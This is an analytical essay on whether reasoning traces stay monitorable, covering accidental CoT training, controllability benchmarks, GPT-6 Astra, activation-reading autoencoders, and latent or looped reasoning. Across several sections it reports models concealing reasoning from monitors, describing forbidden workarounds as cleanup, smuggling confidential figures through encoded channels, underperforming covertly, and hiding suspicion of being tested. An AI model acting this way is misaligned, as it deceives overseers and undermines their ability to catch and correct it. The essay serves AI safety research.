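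Anthropic's accidents were larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three. A technical error exposed reasoning traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. The third, with Opus 4, seems to have happened because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid training on traces at all.

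The 8% error could support a better study than the ones so far. According to an Anthropic passage quoted by a commenter, the error occurred in three areas of training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The commenter wonders whether these models control their traces differently in those areas than in programming, which the error didn't affect. Comparing areas within the same model would avoid differences in data and architecture between releases. The comparison could still miss an effect that spread across areas. In Skaf and colleagues' story task, for example, the model's avoidance of names spread to names that weren't in its training.

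None of this tests readability pressure in particular. The graders were scoring whether a response was good, and when they could see the trace, its style, candour or apparent competence might have swayed them. Developers can conclude from a finding of little effect that a weak, incidental pressure on some of the trajectories did no large, general harm. They can't conclude that a style reward applied to every trace for the whole run would be safe. A finding of harm wouldn't have shown that such a reward is harmful either, since the cause might have been graders punishing admissions.

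Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training, but that the grading errors explain little of the difference. Claude doesn't sharply separate its thinking from its answers and sometimes thinks in the answer, so rewarding good answers may also shape the trace. Greenblatt expects this to weaken the model's habit of writing out reasoning it doesn't need to write out, more than it improves the model's ability to reason without writing.

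### How well models can shape their traces

A model that hides its reasoning while still writing a reasoning trace needs some control over what the trace contains. In March 2026, OpenAI released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this control. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the trace. The problems cover science, general knowledge, tool use and programming. The instruction might be to reason only in lower-case letters, to avoid certain words that would naturally come up in solving the problem, or to add a given word to every sentence. Controllability is the percentage of traces that follow the instruction.

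Across 13 reasoning models, the scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding wasn't the problem. Among open-weight models, larger ones scored somewhat higher, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning made control worse. The score of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

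Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new instructions, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

This supported the protecting view, and the effect of reinforcement learning was the strongest support because it suggested that more training would make traces harder to fake. A possible explanation is that training on final answers never rewards models for obeying instructions about the trace, so the skill decays. OpenAI didn't know the reason and didn't assume the result would last.

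OpenAI acknowledges that obeying a request about capital letters is only a stand-in for evading a monitor, and could be harder or easier. Omitting one incriminating sentence may take much less skill than writing a whole page in lower case. A low score also describes what a model can do when asked, not what it can learn under reward. Baker and colleagues' coding model learned from the penalty to leave its plans out of the trace, whatever it might have scored on a test like this one.

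### The reversal in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later the picture had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives controllability for traces of between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The comparison uses traces of the same length because short traces are easier to control. Suppose a model complies in 60% of short traces and 10% of long ones. If the share of short traces rises from 20% to 80%, its average compliance rises from 20% to 50%, even though its compliance at each length is unchanged. Astra writes shorter traces, so a plain average would have exaggerated the difference. At matched lengths the difference is still very large, and it appears across all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reports.

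When told to alternate capital and small letters, GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace working out how to comply and then failed. Astra wrote the whole derivation in alternating case and got the answer right. In another example, Astra was asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, and it then gave the correct answer.

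The second trace is fluent, calm and entirely in English, but it is useless to a monitor. It is close to what the masking view predicts, except that the model wrote it in response to a request and the question required only recall.

Control also rose over the course of Astra's reinforcement learning, the opposite of what OpenAI had seen in earlier models. The company is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces didn't cause the rise, and quite confident that the architecture didn't. Astra's ability to solve problems without a written trace rose too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a trace, Sol has an even chance of solving a mathematics problem that would take a person 3.6 minutes. For Astra the estimate was 30.9 minutes, although some of the problems may have been in its training data. In the institute's own test of control, Astra complied in 93% of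 samples and Sol in 48%.

### Where the missing evidence went

Astra's monitorability also fell in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything. On the g-mean² measure, monitors given only the trace, or both the trace and the actions, did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths. A monitor given only the actions did better with Astra.

OpenAI attributed most of the fall to short traces that left out or weakened the evidence, many of them empty or nearly empty. The gap largely closed with long traces on three of the tests, which involved sabotage, impossible coding tasks and medical questions with missing evidence. A language reward or a fluency grader could not fix this part of the problem, because an empty trace has no style to improve and rewarding the form of the text does not train the model to write more.

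Some of the fall remained even in longer traces. In one medical test, the prompt includes the patient's opinion of the diagnosis. This opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this test the answers disclosed more about the opinion than the traces did. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's short traces tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol described more openly what it was bypassing. OpenAI finds Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with motivated reasoning, but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

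Those euphemisms fit the masking view better than anything else in the system card, because the sentences read well but make the act harder to recognise. However, the masking view blames pressure on the trace, and OpenAI reports no significant pressure. Astra's traces also weren't especially polished. The UK institute found its reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than that of earlier models and with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

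The gains in action monitoring are less encouraging than they seem, because a model can score better by being worse at hiding what it does. In one sabotage test, Sol and Astra both smuggled out the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata. Astra scored better because it put them in encoded comments that were easier to catch.

OpenAI also tried to provoke evasion. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target, since it seldom did so unprompted. A monitor reading only the trace caught every successful attack when the researchers didn't mention monitoring. After they added one sentence telling Astra that such a monitor was present, the monitor caught a substantially smaller share, although they hadn't asked Astra to evade it. The traces became much shorter, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no trace. A monitor that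 also saw the actions still caught all of them.

A model's actions reveal less when it misbehaves by underperforming on purpose. When told to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both dropped from 84.8% to 68.9% accuracy. When the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading the trace caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers and nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. In a related test, Astra could make itself less monitorable when told to, but not more monitorable, which makes the monitorability scores a little less trustworthy.

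There was a limit to what the models could hide. OpenAI gave them a software task and a secret mathematics problem, and asked them to hide the numerical answer in the code. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that Astra couldn't solve them without writing out some of its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that looked for irrelevant mathematics and had access to the whole record detected the work every time. This agrees with Schulz and colleagues' finding that models struggle to hide calculations in ordinary prose, and it is the best evidence from a leading model that reasoning remains visible when the model needs to write it out to solve a problem.

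The evidence from Astra weakens the argument from incapacity more than the argument from serial computation. Until 2026, people who thought readability training protects reasoning could answer concerns about presentable but empty traces by saying that models were bad at writing them on demand. That reply no longer works for short traces and easy questions. A developer who now adds a readability reward is training a model that can already write an innocent-looking trace on request, and the system card can't show whether the reward would encourage this.

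Another company's model shows behavior similar to Astra's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team says it is turning towards methods that inspect activations directly, partly because it expects monitoring by text to become less effective.

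### Reading what the trace leaves out

One such method turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation vector h from the middle or later layers and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector, giving ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as the fraction of variance explained:

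FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 1 and the rebuilt vectors give 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The trained systems reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions lose 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

That reward doesn't require the description to be readable, or to mean the same thing to a person as it does to the second model. Readability comes from first training both models on ordinary summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and from a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. The same arrangement is supposed to keep a chain of thought readable, and it raises the same concern that the two models could develop a private code written in good English.

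The researchers have some evidence that the descriptions use words in their ordinary sense, not as an arbitrary code. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, the description of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt the activation vector from the edited text, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the change. The model then ended its line on the new rhyme in about half the attempts. If "rabbit" had been an arbitrary code word, replacing it with "mouse" probably wouldn't have produced that rhyme.

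Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not really a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Finding this data provided another check on the descriptions, independent of the method that produced them.

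The most important finding for the reasoning trace comes from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Descriptions of the model's activations indicated that it sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so in its text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the rate at which the model stated it was mostly near zero. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* puts the rate of suspicion in the descriptions at 26% on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on real user traffic.

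An accurate method would produce that contrast between tests and real traffic, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured suspicion. But nobody can observe the model's beliefs independently. The component that writes the description is a copy of a capable language model, and it could infer that the setting is a test from traces of a famous benchmark in the activations, even if the original model made no use of that fact. Ordinary probes have the same problem, because they can detect information that the model doesn't use.

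The descriptions also include made-up details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that descriptions with such errors usually still get the theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and confirm anything important by other means. Lindsey reports in a December 2026 update that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its production monitors, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

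Even if every description were accurate, it would be hard to say why Opus 4.6 left its suspicion out. About 8% of its training episodes exposed its reasoning to graders, it learned from the traces of earlier models, and it may not have needed to write out so brief a thought. Only the first two would count as pressure on the trace, and neither is a reward for readability. The omission does show that a tidy trace from a deployed model can lack something an overseer would want to know. This matters for every other test in an audit, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

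According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. They might suspect it more often, or they might write it down more often when they do. The text alone can't show which, but comparing it with the models' activations could, provided that developers don't train on the result. Dubach worries that rewarding models when descriptions of their activations look harmless would teach them to make their activations look harmless, much as Baker and colleagues' penalty taught a model to make its reasoning trace look harmless.

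## Models that do more of their reasoning without words

A reward on a reasoning trace can depend only on what the model writes. Some newer designs let a model pass intermediate results from one step to the next as internal numbers instead of words, and stronger conventional models can also do more reasoning before they need to write anything. Training for readability might discourage models from reasoning without words, or it might only keep the remaining text readable while more of the reasoning happens internally.

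### Latent chains of thought and looped models

In an ordinary reasoning model, only the chosen token carries over to the next step, and a choice among 200,000 tokens conveys at most about 18 bits (log₂ 200,000). The internal state just before the choice is a vector of thousands of numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits, although much of that would be redundant.

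A latent chain of thought skips the choice of a token. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe the procedure. The model reads the prompt x, takes the vector from its final layer and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this K times, producing the states z₁ to z_K, and then returns to ordinary text and writes the answer y with probability

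p(y | x, z₁…z_K)

A model that reasons in latent steps writes no words between the prompt and the answer. The main attraction is that it uses less compute, because a few latent steps can replace a much longer written trace.

A looped model still writes a token after every pass, but first sends its internal state through some of its layers several times. If L_fixed layers run once and L_loop layers run T times, the effective depth is

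L_eff = L_fixed + T · L_loop

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times, for an effective depth of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. A real example is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company ByteDance, which loops all 48 of its layers. In a study of looped models, Wang and colleagues give its effective depth at the default four loops as 4 × 48 = 192. At eight loops it is 384, with no extra parameters.

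The two designs affect oversight quite differently. A looped model with an effective depth of 192 still has to write a token after every 192 layers of processing, so the argument from serial computation still applies, although the model can do more processing before each token. A model using a latent chain writes no tokens between latent steps, so a 100-layer model that takes six of them can chain together about 700 layers of processing before its first word, and developers can raise that figure by adding steps.

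### What a readability reward can reach

A language reward does nothing by itself to keep a model writing, and in some cases it could encourage the model to stop.

Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right when it reasons in a mixture of languages, 80% when it reasons only in English and 85% when it writes almost nothing. If the only reward is 1 point for each correct answer, mixing languages earns the most. Suppose training then adds a bonus of 0.1 for staying in English, whether or not the answer is right. A nearly empty trace also gets the bonus, so writing almost nothing now earns the most, with an average reward of 0.95 compared with 0.90 for either mixed-language or English reasoning.

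These numbers are invented, and the example only works for a task that the model can do almost as well without writing. If reasoning in English got 89% right, its reward would be 0.99, easily the highest. In the language experiments, reasoning in English on English questions reduced accuracy only slightly, so this problem is probably small for a developer who rewards English.

A developer could instead reward traces for containing the reasoning that leads to the answer. That would discourage models from omitting their reasoning, but a model that had already reached its answer internally could earn the reward by writing out a derivation afterwards.

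Pretraining does more to keep reasoning in words. Astral Codex Ten points out that models learn to use a chain of thought partly by reading people's written reasoning, and says endlessly looping models don't exist because they are hard to train. The internet has no comparable record of people thinking in vectors. This is the best case here for the view that training in readable language protects reasoning, but it depends on the limits of current training methods, and latent methods already get around those limits by learning from a teacher's written reasoning.

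### Training latent states to be readable

Ferreira and colleagues compared two such methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. In CODI, one model is trained as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out the steps and the answer, while the student learns to give the answer after latent steps. Training also pushes the student's internal state just before the answer to resemble the teacher's, but it doesn't match any single latent state to a particular step.

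SIM-CoT adds that tie. A second model, the decoder, learns to recover the kth written step c_k from the kth latent state, which adds a term to the training loss:

L_explain = −Σ_k log p(c_k | z_k)

One of the problems is to find how long it takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day. The written steps are 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60. If the decoder gives the first step a probability of 0.8 and the second a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.22 + 0.69, or about 0.92. Training lowers the loss by making each state easier to turn into the right text.

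This method applies readability pressure to latent reasoning. In one respect the pressure is stronger than a reward for tidy prose, because each state has to contain the information in its step. But a state with thousands of numbers can hold much more information than that, and the loss doesn't require the answer to depend on the part the decoder reads. The method also needs written steps as targets, so it can't supervise reasoning that nobody has written down.

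The accuracy figures for the small Llama models in the study give some idea of when the latent steps matter.

| How the model reasons | School mathematics | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Latent steps (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Decodable latent steps (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| Written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |

Latent steps more than doubled accuracy in mathematics, so the model was probably using them. On the commonsense questions, the model with no steps did best. A decoder might still produce a sensible explanation from SIM-CoT's states on those questions, but the model evidently didn't need it to do that well.

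To show that a decoded step affects the answer, researchers would have to intervene on the model's internal state. For example, they could replace the state that decodes to 3 × 400 = 1,200 with one that decodes to 3 × 500 = 1,500, and check whether the answer changes from 60 to 75. If it stays at 60, the decoded text may describe information that the model carries but doesn't use, a problem that probes also have.

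### Detecting hints without a written trace

Ferreira and colleagues then tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint, which was the correct answer presented as the user's guess. A model counted as relying on the hint only if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The original models used hints at very different rates, so the researchers fine-tuned all of them to exploit hints. Their accuracy with a hint was then above 90%.

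In mathematics, a monitor reading a written trace could often see that the answer didn't follow from the working. If the working leads to 50 and the model then answers 60, the answer must have come from somewhere else. A latent model writes only "The answer is 60", so the monitor has no working to compare with the answer. Written traces were less useful on the commonsense questions, because a plausible explanation can support almost any answer.

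The most consistent monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer. It worked well for models with written steps, latent steps or no steps. Monitors fine-tuned on decoded latent states matched it in mathematics but not on commonsense questions. On new question sets, detection held up fairly well in mathematics but got worse on commonsense questions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more. That is encouraging, but the probe learned from labelled examples of the exact behaviour it was looking for, and developers have few such examples of a model planning sabotage. An ordinary written trace can reveal a plan that nobody thought to train a detector for, an advantage that is lost when the reasoning is latent.

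### Changing the number of loops

Looped models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can change the number of loops while keeping the weights, and therefore any training for readability, the same. Wang and colleagues ran two small Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at four, six and eight loops. They calculated MonitorBench's monitorability score on eight of its tasks, each with a helpful cue in the prompt.

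When the researchers told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal the cue, doubling the loops lowered its monitorability sharply on one task and moderately on two more:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks changed little. Those tasks included health and safety questions where the cue was also a user's guess at the answer, so the form of the cue doesn't explain the difference.

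A drop in ability doesn't explain the result either. The models solved most tasks about as well at eight loops as at four, and across 32 comparisons, changes in accuracy had almost no correlation with changes in monitorability (−0.126). Trace length didn't fully explain the result. In some examples, the model with fewer loops openly relied on the user's guess, while the model with more loops described the guess as an independent check on its own answer or didn't mention it.

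A sentence that presents the guess as an independent check would score perfectly on readability. The weights were the same, so any readability training the model had received did not stop the content from changing when it had more computation per token. This supports the suspicion that such training can keep the text readable while the text discloses less.

The evidence is narrow, though. The clear declines came when the researchers told the models to hide the cue or evade a monitor. The logic task had 50 questions, and the comparison used only those on which the cue helped at all three depths. Ouro runs four loops by default, so eight is well outside its usual setting.

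Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier because the models also differed in their data and training. Together, the results suggest that the main concern, on some tasks, is the amount of unwritten computation. It may matter less whether a model gets it by looping its layers or by having more of them.

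### The dispute over Astra's architecture

That question had become a public argument a month earlier. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of GPT-6 Astra's development, reported that OpenAI had built the model with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction. Many safety researchers had feared that commercial pressure would lead companies to "neuralese", their term for reasoning that a model does in its own internal numbers.

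Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo responded with expletives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still treated the design as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

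If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is not reasoning through thousands of layers between words, and it would still have to write out a long plot in stages. Astral Codex Ten argues that eight layers' worth of looping is no worse in this respect than building eight layers, and that nobody objected when developers made models deeper by adding layers. The blog guesses, purely for illustration, that GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has 180.

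OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) finds that released frontier models have stayed at around 100 layers since GPT-3 in 2020. If so, doubling the depth would depart from recent practice, which weakens the comparison with ordinary growth.

A more serious limitation is that depth measures how many steps a model can take before writing, but is a poor guide to how much it accomplishes in them. The UK institute's estimate of the length of mathematics problem a model can solve without a reasoning trace rose more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, though training data may explain part of that. Even so, a model whose depth is at most twice GPT-4's has become far better at unwritten reasoning, so modest depth doesn't guarantee modest unwritten capability. A limit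 on depth also doesn't help much with brief decisions, such as whether to cheat.

Looping could also shorten traces because each token takes more computation. With a budget of 240,000 layer passes per answer, a model with 120 layers can write 2,000 tokens, while one looped to an effective depth of 240 can write only 1,000. Astral Codex Ten describes this trade-off between the quality and the number of tokens. The trade-off may have contributed to Astra's short traces, which were the main reason monitors did worse with that model, but OpenAI has not said so.

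Some critics objected more to the precedent than to the depth. Hashim reports that they wanted a norm against giving up any monitorability for performance, and saw even a small step as breaking it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper in which researchers asked developers to report such changes. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had been raising concerns about the legibility of its models. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the lead authors of the 2025 position paper. OpenAI said that it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

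A norm of this sort pressures developers to keep reasoning readable. Unlike a reward on the reasoning trace, it can rule out an architecture before training begins. Its commercial weakness is that a company that gives up the efficiency gains from greater computational depth has to trust its competitors to do the same. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that greater depth already makes training 1.6 times as efficient at a small scale, and they project a gain of 3.1 times at the scale of large modern training runs.

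### What makes models better at reasoning without writing

In November, OpenAI published a broader study of the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect models' unwritten capability and their control over their traces. They call these two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their traces. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

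The finding about reinforcement learning complicates OpenAI's more hopeful result from March, when such training cut controllability more than tenfold. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the models in March followed instructions 38% to 69% of the time in their final answers, far more often than in their traces. They could already write in the required way, so their control over the trace could rise without any new writing skill, which makes the reversal less surprising.

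The finding about model-generated data may be directly relevant to readability training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on hundreds of thousands of tidy reasoning samples, and models had written most of that text. If training on such samples increases control, then a common way of making traces readable also makes them easier to fake. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI's category is much wider than tidy traces.

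Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning traces were no better at evading a monitor.

The link with pretraining is harder for a developer to avoid. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the average

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(token_i | earlier tokens)

over the N tokens of a test set. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. With natural logarithms, that means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

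A plausible reason for the link is that most text leaves out the working. If a web page states that 17 × 24 = 408 without showing the steps, a model can predict "408" confidently only by remembering the product or calculating it internally. Pretraining on such pages rewards unwritten reasoning before anyone scores a trace for readability.

The history of OpenAI's models fits this explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that their perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. During the flat period, models improved mainly by learning to reason in writing. According to figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical log-perplexities of about 0.90, while their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities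 rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. Researchers formed much of their confidence in reading traces during those years, when new ability came largely through written reasoning, which is no longer the case.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), posted on 5 December, argues that the link is general. It collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a reasoning trace, and calls on every leading developer to publish the relationship. A correlation across successive models can't isolate the effect of perplexity, because later models also had different architectures and more reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's study is consistent with this argument. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make systems monitorable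 are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they reach a milestone such as a successor to monitors that read reasoning traces. Pachocki lists as a flaw that perplexity doesn't measure gains from written reasoning. That flaw is close to an advantage for keeping reasoning visible, because a limit on perplexity would restrain what models can do without writing out their reasoning and leave them free to improve by writing more. A readability reward affects only the style of what they write.

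Kaplan replied on 4 December that such a limit would be easy to get around and could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. If reinforcement learning also gives models more control over the trace, the limit might weaken monitoring in some ways even as it protects it in others. Kaplan accepts that better-pretrained models can reason internally without showing it, but thinks monitors can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox, if the monitors improve along with the models they watch.

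Developers can already gain some visibility into a model's reasoning by using more computation. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long reasoning trace sometimes matched a larger model with a short one and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computation to match the larger one, and a company answering millions of requests would need that extra computation for each of them.
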